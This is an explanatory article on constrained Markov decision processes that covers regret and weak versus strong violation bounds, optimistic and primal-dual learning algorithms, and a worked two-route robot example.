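# What regret and violation bounds for constrained MDPs guarantee

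## What is a constrained MDP, and what is a learner in one asked to do?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent acts step by step. Each action moves the agent to a new state, partly by chance, and each step brings a reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), steps also incur a cost, and the total cost must stay within a limit on average. This suits problems whose goals are hard to combine into one number. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly and also keep out of people's way. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, call the CMDP a standard framework for safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error under safety constraints. They list driving, robotics, health care and large language models among the field's applications.

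If the agent knows the model, it can compute its best behaviour. Regret and violation bounds concern an agent that has to learn the model by acting, so it may break the limit while still learning which behaviours do so.

### The model and the constraint

A finite-horizon CMDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. Every episode begins in the same state. At step h, the agent sees its state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward rₕ(s,a) and a cost cₕ(s,a), each between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability pₕ(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that the reward, cost and transition probabilities at each step depend only on the current state and action.

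Costs may be noisy. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) treats each step's cost as a random number between 0 and 1 with mean cₕ(s,a). *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) lets the cost depend on the next state as well. Neither change affects the theory of expected costs, which depends only on the mean cost.

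A policy π gives, for every step and state, a probability for each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Running π for H steps produces a trajectory: the states, actions and costs that occur in that episode. The costs along it add up to the realized cost C, a random number between 0 and H. The average of C over all the trajectories that π could produce is the expected cost J(π). With V(π) for the expected total reward, the problem takes the form that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give it in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*:

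maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to J(π) ≤ τ.

The number τ is the expected-cost threshold. The inequality limits an average, so J(π) is the same whether ten trajectories each have a cost of 1 or one has a cost of 10 and the other nine have a cost of 0.

Conventions vary between papers. Yu and colleagues minimise a loss, while Liu and colleagues maximise a reward. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) requires a "constraint reward" to stay above a threshold, and other papers require a cost to stay below one. Changing signs converts one version into the other. Many papers also allow several constraints, but all the main ideas appear with one.

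### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has H = 10 steps and a threshold of τ = 1. Its only real decision is which route to pick at the first step.

The long route earns 0.4 per step, 4 in total, and costs nothing. The short route earns 1 per step, 10 in total. With probability 0.2 the short route turns out to be crowded, and then every step on it costs 1, which makes 10 for the episode. Otherwise it costs 0. (For the first step to cost 1 on a crowded route, the cost has to depend on where the step leads, as Feinstein and colleagues allow.)

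Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the threshold. Always taking the long route is well within the limit but earns only 4. Now let the robot take the short route with probability x. Then

J = 2x and V = 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x.

Reward rises with x, so the best policy sets x as high as the constraint allows. This is x = ½, where the expected cost reaches the limit of 1 and the expected reward is 7. Of the two deterministic policies, one earns 3 less reward and the other violates the constraint.

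### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an ordinary MDP, choosing actions at random never helps. Feinstein and colleagues explain intuitively that the value of a random action is a weighted average of the values of the actions it mixes, and an average cannot be better than the best of them. This argument fails with two criteria. They repeat an older example, much like the robot's, in which going left incurs only one kind of cost and going right only another. An even mix gives half of each. No deterministic policy achieves that pair of costs, and no policy improves on one of the two without worsening the other.

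The best action in one state of a CMDP can also depend on how often the agent starts in another, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with a small example. An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on the main reward and 1 on a second reward whose expected value must not fall below 0. On the left it can stay and earn nothing, or cross over, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and earns an average main reward of 0.5. Always staying earns 0.25, and always crossing breaks the constraint. But if the agent starts on the left no more than half the time, it can always cross. Backward induction, the usual way of solving an MDP, therefore fails, because it works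 back from the last step and picks the best action in each state separately. Efroni and colleagues make the same point about CMDPs in general and use linear programming instead.

The linear program rests on a change of variable. The occupancy measure of a policy is the collection of probabilities

qₕ(s,a) = the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a.

Expected cost is a sum of expected costs per step, and the expected cost of step h is the cost of each state and action weighted by its probability. So

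J(π) = Σ qₕ(s,a) · cₕ(s,a), summed over all h, s and a.

J is a sum of the q's, each multiplied by a fixed cost, so it is linear in q. Expected reward is linear in q for the same reason. Neither is generally linear in the policy's action probabilities, because these multiply one another over several steps.

A table of numbers q is an occupancy measure if its entries are non-negative, the probability of being in state s at step h equals the total probability flowing into s from step h − 1, and the probabilities at the first step match the starting state. These conditions are also linear, so the CMDP becomes a linear program that maximises a linear function of q under linear constraints, one of which is J ≤ τ. To recover the policy from the solution, divide qₕ(s,a) by the sum of qₕ(s,b) over all actions b, which gives the probability of taking action a in state s at step h. In states that the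 policy never reaches, any choice will do. Learning papers still use this formulation. For example, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) writes its constraints as linear inequalities in q.

The coin flip comes from the geometry of the problem. The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. The cost constraint makes a flat cut through this solid. The best remaining point may lie on the cut, partway along an edge between two of the original corners, which makes it a mixture of two deterministic policies. For the robot, the solid is a line segment from "always long" to "always short", and τ = 1 cuts it in the middle.

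But an optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that when later rewards count for progressively less, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one constraint and uses one extra action, at the start.

Some people object to randomised policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects to policies under which a self-driving car changes lanes at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises accountability and explainability, since a customer may reasonably ask why a website chose what to show them at random. These objections are fair, but requiring a deterministic policy limits the robot to a reward of 4 instead of 7. It also makes the computation harder, because finding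 the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost constraint is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. McMahan's algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time. The learning bounds mostly compare the learner with the best randomised policy.

### Learning over K episodes

The learner is given S, A, H and τ, but not the transition probabilities and usually not the rewards or costs. Learning lasts K episodes. Before episode k, the learner chooses a policy πₖ using everything it saw in earlier episodes. It runs πₖ for H steps and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. Then it updates its estimates, typically by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state and averaging the rewards and costs observed for that state and action.

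The learner never observes J(πₖ). After an episode on the short route, the robot has seen a total cost of 0 or 10, but not the expected cost of 2. The learner can therefore only estimate the violation, and the proof of a violation bound has to show that the true violation stays small anyway.

Three sums measure how well the learning went. Let π* be the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Then, with each sum running over k = 1 to K:

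Regret = Σ ( V(π*) − V(πₖ) )

Weak violation = Σ ( J(πₖ) − τ )

Strong violation = Σ max( 0, J(πₖ) − τ )

In the robot's case, one episode adds the following amounts:

| Policy in the episode | Expected reward | Expected cost | Added to regret | Added to weak violation | Added to strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 4 | 0 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Half and half | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
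| Always short | 10 | 2 | −3 | +1 | +1 |

Efroni and colleagues note that regret can be negative, because a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than π* does. A robot that took the short route in every episode would have a regret of −3K, but it would break the constraint every time. A regret bound therefore means little without a violation bound. For the same reason, some papers also keep only the positive terms of the regret and call the result strong regret.

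The two violation columns differ only in the first row, where the weak sum counts a safe episode as negative violation. A robot that alternated between the pure routes would therefore have a weak violation of zero and a strong violation of K/2. A bound on the strong sum implies the same bound on the weak sum, but not vice versa. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue for the strong measure by citing cases such as automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do harm that later caution can't undo. This seems a sound objection to offsetting between episodes, though each term of the strong sum is still an average over trajectories.

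The terminology can mislead because it varies between papers. Yu and colleagues call the strong sum "hard constraint violation". *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* uses "hard" to mean that the expected cost stays within its threshold in every episode, with high probability. Liu and colleagues sum the signed terms and then replace a negative total with zero, which is still the weak measure.

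Most of the theorems have a confidence parameter δ, and the stated bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The remaining probability, at most δ, covers cases where the learner is misled by unrepresentative data, such as a run of quiet days on the short route. δ is not the probability that a trajectory has a high cost.

Many theorems also assume that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose expected cost is below τ by a positive margin, called the Slater gap. The long route is such a policy, with a gap of 1. Liu et al., Müller et al. and Zuo et al. make this assumption, but Yu et al. do not.

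### What growth like √K means

Most of these bounds are a constant times √K, up to logarithmic factors, which is written Õ(√K). The constant grows with the number of states and the horizon. Dividing by K gives a bound on the average per episode, which shrinks like 1/√K.

Suppose a theorem limits the total violation over K episodes to 10√K. As K increases, this limit grows without bound, but the average violation it permits per episode goes to zero. Over 100 episodes, the total can reach 100, an average excess of 1 per episode, which is as large as the robot's threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, the total can reach 1,000, an average of 0.1. Over a million episodes, the total can reach 10,000, an average of 0.01.

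Halving the average takes four times as many episodes when the bound grows like √K, and sixteen times as many when it grows like K to the power 3/4, so researchers work hard to lower the exponent. Yu and colleagues reduced it from 3/4 to 1/2 for a difficult class of CMDPs in which rewards and costs may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They call √K the optimal rate, and Müller and colleagues also cite known lower bounds of that order. Violation can be lower than √K, however. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner that starts out knowing a strictly safe policy can achieve zero violation with high probability while keeping regret of order √K.

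A small average doesn't show which episodes went wrong, but a strong bound limits how many exceeded the threshold by a given margin, as Müller and colleagues show. If the strong violation is at most B, then at most B/ε episodes had an expected cost of τ + ε or more, because each of them adds at least ε to the sum. So with B = 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, the robot could have run the always-short policy, which exceeds the threshold by 1, in at most 1,000 of them. A weak bound of the same size would allow that policy in 5,500 episodes if the robot took the long route in the other 4,500.

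## How do optimistic algorithms bound the violation?

An optimistic algorithm plans as if the unknown parts of the CMDP were as favourable as the data allow. This is a standard way to explore in ordinary reinforcement learning. A rarely tried action might be very good, so the learner keeps trying it until it has enough data to rule that out. Efroni and colleagues extended the idea to CMDPs with two algorithms, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus. Both use optimistic estimates of cost as well as reward, so they will run policies that break the constraint. Their violation bounds limit the total excess cost of those policies.

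Neither algorithm needs a strictly safe policy. Some policy has to satisfy the constraint, but the learner doesn't have to know which one.

### One episode of OptCMDP

For every episode, the learner goes through the same six steps.

1. Count the visits. For each step h, state s and action a, let n be the number of earlier episodes in which the agent took action a in state s at step h.
2. Use those visits to estimate the mean rewards and costs and the transition probabilities.
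3. Put a confidence interval around every estimate. For a cost, the interval extends about √(L/n) to either side, where L is a logarithm of order ln(SAHK/δ). For a transition probability with estimate p̂, it extends about 2√(p̂(1 − p̂)L/n), plus a smaller term that shrinks like 1/n.
4. Form the set of plausible CMDPs, which are all those whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie inside the intervals.
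5. Choose a plausible CMDP and a policy together. The policy's expected cost in the chosen CMDP must be at most τ, and its expected reward there should be as high as possible.
6. Run the policy for one episode and add the new observations to the counts.

Step 5 searches over models as well as policies. The learner can set every cost to the bottom of its interval and every reward to the top, because lower costs only loosen the constraint and higher rewards only improve the objective. It still has to search over the transition probabilities. These are multiplied by the policy's action probabilities in the expected cost, so the problem is no longer linear in the unknowns.

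Efroni and colleagues get around this with a larger version of the occupancy measure. Let zₕ(s,a,s′) be the probability that at step h the agent is in state s, takes action a and moves to s′. If the confidence interval around the estimated transition probability p̂ has half-width β, then zₕ(s,a,s′) must lie between (p̂ − β) and (p̂ + β) times the sum of zₕ(s,a,y) over all next states y. This constraint is linear in z, as are the objective and the other constraints, so one linear program finds both the policy and the model. Dividing z by its sums recovers each of them.

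### Subtracting a bonus instead

The extended linear program has on the order of S²AH variables and as many constraints, and the learner solves a new one for every episode. With 4 actions and 10 steps, the program has about 4,000 variables for 10 states and about 40 million for 1,000 states.

OptCMDP-bonus is cheaper. It keeps the estimated transition probabilities as they are and moves all the uncertainty into the costs and rewards. From the estimated cost of each action in each state, it subtracts a bonus:

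b = (half-width of the cost interval) + H × (half-widths of the transition intervals, summed over next states).

The factor H appears because a mistake about the next state can change the cost of the rest of the episode by at most H. The algorithm adds the same bonus to the reward. The result is an ordinary CMDP with known parameters, and its linear program has only about SAH variables, or 400 in the small example and 40,000 in the large one.

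In the same year, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues proposed a very similar algorithm in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*. Its bonus is smaller, about H√(2L/n), and has no sum over next states. The smaller bonus is enough because it only has to cover the error in evaluating the best safe policy π*, while the bonus of Efroni and colleagues covers the error for every policy at once.

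### Why the best safe policy stays available

Suppose every interval contains the true value. Then the true CMDP is one of the plausible ones. The policy π* has an expected cost of at most τ in the true CMDP, so π* together with the true CMDP satisfies the constraint in step 5. The linear program therefore has a solution, and its optimal value is at least V(π*). OptCMDP-bonus achieves the same result with bonuses large enough that it does not overestimate any policy's expected cost.

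The same argument applies to every policy that satisfies the real constraint, not only π*, so the optimistic constraint never excludes a safe policy. But it also admits policies that are unsafe in the real CMDP and would be safe in some other plausible one. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* makes the same observation about the optimistic step in its algorithm, and adds a safeguard for that reason.

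Suppose the robot from the previous section knows everything except how often the short route is crowded. Suppose also that a fifth of its n trips on that route were crowded, and that the interval for the crowding probability is 0.2 ± 1/√n, leaving out logarithms. The lowest plausible crowding probability is then 0.2 − 1/√n. The robot takes the short route with the highest probability x for which the lowest plausible expected cost, 10x(0.2 − 1/√n), is at most 1.

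| Trips on the short route so far | Lowest plausible crowding probability | Probability x of the short route | True expected cost | Excess over τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2,500 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

For the first 100 trips the robot always takes the short route, because there is a plausible CMDP in which this costs no more than 1. After that it becomes more careful, but as long as the interval contains the true probability, x never falls below ½ and the expected cost never falls below the threshold of 1. Liu and colleagues approach the threshold from the safe side by shifting the cost estimates upwards, but their method requires knowing a strictly safe policy in advance.

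### From estimation errors to √K

The proof starts by comparing the true expected cost of the policy πₖ with the expected cost that the linear program calculated for it. Call the calculated cost Ĵₖ. Then

J(πₖ) − τ = [ J(πₖ) − Ĵₖ ] + [ Ĵₖ − τ ].

The second bracket is never positive, because every policy the linear program can return satisfies Ĵₖ ≤ τ. So the excess cost in episode k is at most the size of the first bracket, which is the error in the calculated cost. In the robot's case, the error and the excess are equal. After 400 trips, the policy's calculated cost is 1 and its true cost is 1.33, so both are 0.33.

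The value difference lemma, a standard identity, breaks the error down by steps. At each step of running πₖ in the real environment, the learner's model is wrong by some amount about the current cost and about the probabilities of the next states, each of which leads to some further cost. The total error is the sum of these mistakes over the H steps, averaged over the trajectories that πₖ produces in that environment. Even large mistakes about states that πₖ never reaches therefore add nothing to the error.

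The error in the current cost is of order 1/√n, the width of its interval. The error from predicting the next state is usually larger. If a next state has probability p, the error in estimating p is of order √(p/n), and the remaining cost from that state is at most about H. If at most N next states are possible, the square roots of their probabilities add up to at most √N, so the total error from predicting the next state is of order H√(N/n).

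Each visit to a state and action therefore adds an error proportional to 1/√n, but it also raises n by one. Over many visits the errors add up to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

At each step h, the K episodes make K visits in all, and these are spread over the SA combinations of state and action. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with K/(SA) for each combination, and then it comes to 2√(SAK). Adding up the H steps and multiplying by H√N gives

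strong violation ≤ Õ( H²√(SANK) ).

In the robot example, the plan underestimates the cost of a short trip by 10/√n, so each trip adds an excess of at most 10/√n, and n trips add at most 20√n. After 10,000 trips, the total excess can be at most 2,000. The table's formula gives an actual total of about 1,900 over about 18,000 episodes, or roughly 0.1 per episode.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the excess falls steadily. Once the learner has explored one route enough to learn that it is too costly, a route it has hardly tried may look best, and the excess can jump back up. The number of such jumps is limited because each one reduces the remaining uncertainty.

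### Why this bounds strong violation

The proof makes the comparison with Ĵₖ separately in each episode, so it never uses a safe episode to offset an unsafe one. The excess in an episode is at most that episode's error, which is at least zero, so the sum of the positive excesses is at most the sum of the errors. The same reasoning applies to strong regret, since the linear program's value is at least V(π*) in every episode and any shortfall of the policy's true value below the program's value is again an estimation error.

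This depends on solving the constrained problem exactly in every episode. Efroni and colleagues' other two algorithms, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, replace the constraint with a penalty that they adjust as they go, and their bounds cover only weak violation. Citations can miss this difference. For example, a comparison table in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists Efroni and colleagues as bounding only weak violation and as needing a strictly safe policy to exist. Both are true of the two penalty algorithms, but neither is true of OptCMDP or OptCMDP-bonus.

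### Where the failure probability enters

Everything so far assumed that the intervals contain the true values. Efroni and colleagues list three ways in which the data can mislead the learner:

- an average reward or cost lies outside its interval at some point during learning;
- an estimated transition probability does;
- the agent visits some state and action much less often than its policies made likely.

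The last item is needed because the proof averages errors over possible trajectories, while the visit counts come from the observed ones. If this failure event does not occur, the actual number of visits is at least half the expected number, minus a small correction.

Each item gets a third of δ, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. This bound covers every state, action, step and episode of learning at once, which is why SAHK appears inside the logarithm L. Lowering δ widens the intervals only slightly. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and K = 40,000, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the main part of the transition intervals by about 10%.

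If a failure occurs, the theorem does not bound the violation. A robot that happens to see very few crowded days could keep taking the short route long after it should have cut back according to the table.

### What the formula is, exactly

Unlike the formula above, the theorem printed by Efroni and colleagues omits the number of actions A from its leading term, which it gives as √(SNH⁴K), or H²√(SNK). This seems to be a slip. The lemma that adds up the visits contains √(SAH²K), and multiplying this by H√N gives a term that includes A, but the next line omits it. The printed bound also can't hold in general. An ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose constraint never matters, and its regret has a known lower bound of order √(SAH³K), which exceeds the printed upper bound when A is much larger than SH.

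The other quantity to check is N, which Efroni and colleagues define as the maximum number of non-zero transition probabilities. Their proof uses it as the number of states that can follow a given state and action, so it is at most S and can be much smaller. In a grid where each move has two possible outcomes, N is 2 regardless of the grid's size.

Liu and colleagues restate the bound as H²√(S³AK), which is easy to mistake for the original. They explain in a footnote that they replaced N with S²A, the number of combinations of state, action and next state. This is a valid but very loose upper limit on N. With 10 states and 4 actions, it allows for 400 possible next states when there are only 10. With N = S, the corrected formula becomes H²S√(AK), which is smaller by a factor of √S. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives the same expression,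 written as √(S²AH⁴K), for this standard style of proof.

### When the bound starts to mean something

An episode costs at most H, so the violation over K episodes can't exceed KH, whatever the learner does. A theorem is only informative once its bound falls below that. For the version of Liu and colleagues, this requires

H²√(S³AK) < KH, which means K > H²S³A.

For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the bound breaks even at 400,000 episodes. The corrected formula with N = S breaks even at H²S²A = 40,000 episodes, and with N = 2 it would break even at 8,000. The table compares these with two sharper bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms.

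| Bound | Leading term | Violation measure | Break-even for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, as restated by Liu and colleagues | H²√(S³AK) | strong | 400,000 |
| OptCMDP, corrected, with N = S | H²S√(AK) | strong | 40,000 |
| Brantley and colleagues | S√(AH³K) | weak | 4,000 |
| Liu, Li and Yang | √(SAH³K) | weak | 400 |

Breaking even is a weak guarantee because it only rules out an average excess of H per episode. Guaranteeing an average excess of at most 0.1 in this example takes 10,000 times as many episodes, which is 400 million for OptCMDP with N = S and 4 million for the sharpest bound.

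The transition intervals of OptCMDP include a factor of 2√L, and the break-even point grows with its square. With δ = 0.05, this factor alone raises the break-even point from 40,000 to about 4 million.

The bound for OptCMDP-bonus has the same leading term as OptCMDP's, but it also includes a term that doesn't depend on K, S²H⁴A(NH + S). In the example, this term is 440 million, so the bound can't fall below KH until K passes 44 million. The matching term for OptCMDP is about 53,000. Liu and colleagues leave such terms out of their comparison, so the two algorithms look equally good there.

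The large term comes from the bonuses. Subtracting them can push the calculated cost of an episode down to about −√S·H², or −316 in the example, although no real episode costs less than zero. Algorithms for ordinary MDPs avoid this by raising negative values to zero at each step. Efroni and colleagues could not find a way to do that inside a linear program, and they leave open whether any efficient method exists.

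The theorems guarantee these figures for every CMDP of a given size, including the hardest, so the algorithms may behave well sooner. The robot with a single unknown, for example, was close to its threshold after a few thousand trips. But someone who wants to rely on the proof alone needs K to be far beyond break-even.

### Sharper rates

Two of the bounds in the table improve on OptCMDP, for different reasons. Brantley and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner can pool its visits across all H steps, which saves a factor of √H. They state their result for the signed average, but their proof also bounds each episode's excess separately, so the result should extend to strong violation. Their guarantee holds after any number of episodes, and their algorithm, unlike OptCMDP, doesn't need to know K in advance to set its intervals.

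Their bound contains a factor of √S that the best results for ordinary MDPs avoid. Those results rely on the optimal policy being best from every state, which need not be true in a CMDP, as the example with the left and right states showed. Brantley and colleagues identify this as the obstacle. Liu, Li and Yang overcome it by updating the transition estimates only when a visit count has doubled and by planning with a penalty on cost. Their leading term matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, though they prove this for weak violation and, for simplicity, assume the reward and cost functions are known.

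For strong violation, recent work has mostly extended the √K rate to harder settings. Zhu and colleagues prove it for costs that an adversary may change every episode, without assuming that a strictly safe policy exists. In their setting, the learner sees all the costs after each episode, including those of actions it did not take. Yu and colleagues get their √K bound from a penalty update that adds up only positive estimated violations. Zuo and colleagues bound strong violation by a constant, up to logarithmic factors, once K is large enough, but their regret bound rises to order K to the power 5/6.

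OptCMDP needs a lot of computation to achieve its strong bound because it solves linear programs over occupancy measures. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) credits Efroni and colleagues with the first strong bounds of order √K for general CMDPs, but calls solving these programs highly inefficient in practice. Efroni and colleagues also expected this inefficiency in large state spaces, and noted that most algorithms in practical use adjust a penalty instead.

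## Why do primal-dual bounds let safe episodes offset unsafe ones?

Primal-dual algorithms replace the constraint with a weighted penalty on cost. In each episode the learner tries to maximise reward minus the weight times cost, which is an unconstrained MDP problem. Afterwards it raises the weight if the expected cost was above the threshold and lowers it if the cost was below. A lower weight makes costly behaviour attractive again, so each safe episode helps to bring about a later unsafe one. The usual proofs bound only the weak violation, which is the signed sum of each episode's expected cost minus the threshold, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

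### A price on cost

The method starts from the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ( J(π) − τ ), with λ ≥ 0.

Each unit of expected cost above τ lowers the objective by λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and each unit below τ raises it by the same amount.

Suppose an opponent sees π and then chooses λ to minimise L. If π violates the constraint, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If π satisfies the constraint, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = V(π). Maximising L against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the CMDP. CMDPs also have strong duality, so the outcome is still V(π*) if the opponent chooses λ first.

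For the robot with two routes, which takes the short route with probability x,

L = 4 + 6x − λ(2x − 1) = 4 + λ + (6 − 2λ)x.

When λ is below 3, always taking the short route is best and L is 10 − λ. When λ is above 3, always taking the long route is best and L is 4 + λ. The opponent therefore chooses λ* = 3, where both routes give L = 7, the reward of the best safe policy. This λ* is the exchange rate between reward and cost, since the short route earns 6 more reward for 2 more cost, or 3 per unit.

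With this multiplier, however, every x gives the same L, so the right multiplier alone isn't enough to make the robot choose x = ½. This causes much of the trouble with these algorithms.

If a strictly safe policy exists, it puts an upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ*. Since π* maximizes the Lagrangian L at λ*, a policy π₀ that stays below τ by a gap g must satisfy V(π₀) + λ*g ≤ V(π*). This gives λ* ≤ (V(π*) − V(π₀))/g, which is at most H/g. In the robot example, the long route has a gap of 1, so λ* is at most (7 − 4)/1 = 3.

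### The two updates

Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms of this kind. OptDual-CMDP computes the best policy for the current price from scratch in each episode, using the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. OptPrimalDual-CMDP only adjusts the policy it already has, by mirror ascent:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) · exp( ηQₖ(s,a) ).

Here Qₖ(s,a) is the expected reward minus λₖ times the expected cost when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows πₖ. The symbol ∝ means the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. Actions with a high Qₖ(s,a) become more likely and the others less likely, at a rate set by the step size η.

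Both algorithms then update the price by a projected gradient step:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η( J(πₖ) − τ ), moved back into the allowed range if it falls outside.

The range starts at zero, and OptPrimalDual-CMDP also gives it an upper limit. The two updates may use different step sizes. The learner doesn't know Q or J, so it uses optimistic estimates of them, like those in OptCMDP.

These updates need much less computation than a linear program. OptDual-CMDP can use backward induction, because the Lagrange multipliers move the constraints into the objective and leave an unconstrained MDP. OptPrimalDual-CMDP only has to evaluate its current policy, working back from the last step. It can also raise negative cost estimates to zero at each step, which avoids the very large constant term of OptCMDP-bonus.

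The updates also work when a neural network represents the policy, because they only require small improvements to it. This is one reason these methods dominate in practice, and why a weakness in them matters beyond small tabular problems.

### What the proof adds up

Suppose the price starts at zero and has no upper limit. Each episode adds at least η( J(πₖ) − τ ) to it, because moving a negative price back to zero only raises it. Adding up all K updates gives

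Σ ( J(πₖ) − τ ) ≤ λ at the end ÷ η.

The dual variable is thus a running total of the violation, scaled by η. If the dual variable stays below a constant and η is of order 1/√K, the total is at most of order √K. Estimation errors add another term of order √K, as they do for OptCMDP. But the running total falls after every safe episode, so it bounds only the weak violation.

With an upper limit Λ on the price, the proof needs another step. Mirror ascent guarantees that the policies do nearly as well, at the prices they faced, as π* would have done. The price update guarantees that the prices do nearly as well for the opponent as any fixed price λ between 0 and Λ. Together these give, for every such λ,

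Σ ( V(π*) − V(πₖ) ) + λ Σ ( J(πₖ) − τ ) ≤ B,

where B is of order √K. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret. For the violation, set λ = Λ and use the fact that no policy has a larger L than π* at λ*. The regret is then at least −λ* times the weak violation, so

(Λ − λ*) · Σ ( J(πₖ) − τ ) ≤ B.

The comparison uses one fixed λ, which multiplies the whole signed sum. Bounding strong violation this way would require λ to be Λ in unsafe episodes and zero in safe ones.

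The last inequality also requires Λ to exceed λ*. Liu, Li and Yang, who also measure weak violation, have the corresponding difference in the denominator of their bound. Efroni and colleagues give the upper limit as ρ, the ratio (V(π*) − V(π₀))/g from above, which seems to be a slip. For the robot, ρ is 3, and a multiplier that can't exceed 3 never makes the short route unattractive. Starting from x = ½, mirror ascent would raise x until the multiplier reached 3 and would never lower x after that, so the violation would grow in proportion to K. Efroni and colleagues remark that a higher limit also works, and 2ρ is enough.

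### A run of the dual algorithm

Safe episodes actually offset unsafe ones in the robot example, so the cancellation is not just a gap in the proof. Suppose the robot knows the environment exactly and runs OptDual-CMDP for K = 10,000 episodes. The prescribed step size for the Lagrange multiplier is ρ/(H√K) = 0.003.

The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot takes the short route at first. Each short episode exceeds the threshold by 1 and raises the multiplier by 0.003, so the multiplier reaches 3 after 1,000 episodes. At 3, the two routes tie. If ties go to the short route, the robot takes it once more, which raises the multiplier to 3.003 and makes the long route better. A long episode lowers the multiplier back to 3, and the robot alternates between the routes from then on.

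The alternation adds nothing to the weak violation, which stays at about 1,000, or H√K. But half of the last 9,000 episodes exceed the threshold by 1, which adds 4,500 to the strong violation and brings it to about 5,500. Without the initial phase, the weak violation would be 0 and the strong violation K/2, as for the alternating robot described earlier.

The alternation would continue even with more episodes or a smaller step size. Backward induction returns a deterministic policy, and neither of the robot's deterministic policies is optimal, so the policy in every episode is suboptimal even though the average over episodes approaches the best mixture.

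### Why gradual updates also oscillate

Mirror ascent can produce a randomised policy, so the robot could settle at x = ½ with a Lagrange multiplier of 3, but x and the multiplier circle around these values instead. The probability x rises whenever the multiplier is below 3, even if x is already above ½, and the multiplier rises whenever x is above ½, even if the multiplier is already above 3. Both therefore overshoot.

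With η = 0.01 in both updates, and a start at x = ½ and a price of zero, one cycle looks roughly like this:

| Episode | Price | Probability x of the short route | Expected cost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | The short route is cheap, so x rises |
| 320 | 3 | almost 1 | 2 | The cost is too high, so the price keeps rising |
| 650 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | The short route is expensive, so x falls |
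| 970 | 3 | almost 0 | 0 | The cost is below the threshold, so the price keeps falling |
| 1,290 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | The cycle starts again |

The dual variable returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so the weak violation is zero. The strong violation averages about 0.46 per episode, nearly as much as under strict alternation. Halving η makes the cycle twice as long but leaves its height almost unchanged.

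Müller and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, with one constraint that conflicted with the reward, because a learner could otherwise satisfy it easily. They tried six settings for each algorithm, reported the best, and averaged over five runs. The policies of OptPrimalDual-CMDP swung in and out of violation throughout the experiment. A larger learning rate made them swing faster, but no learning rate reduced the swings.

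This algorithm did better on weak violation and weak regret than the one Müller and colleagues proposed, so someone who compared only those totals would have chosen the method that kept violating the constraint.

### Damping the oscillation

The remedy of Müller and colleagues is regularisation: extra terms in the Lagrangian that pull the policy and the price towards the middle. With a weight α > 0, the regularised Lagrangian is

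L(π, λ) + α( entropy of π + λ²/2 ).

Entropy is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. The entropy term therefore adds a bonus of −α·log π(a|s) to each action in the updates, which is larger for rarely used actions. The opponent minimizes the Lagrangian, so the λ² term pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. In the updates, the learner multiplies the old λ by 1 − ηα before adding the new violation.

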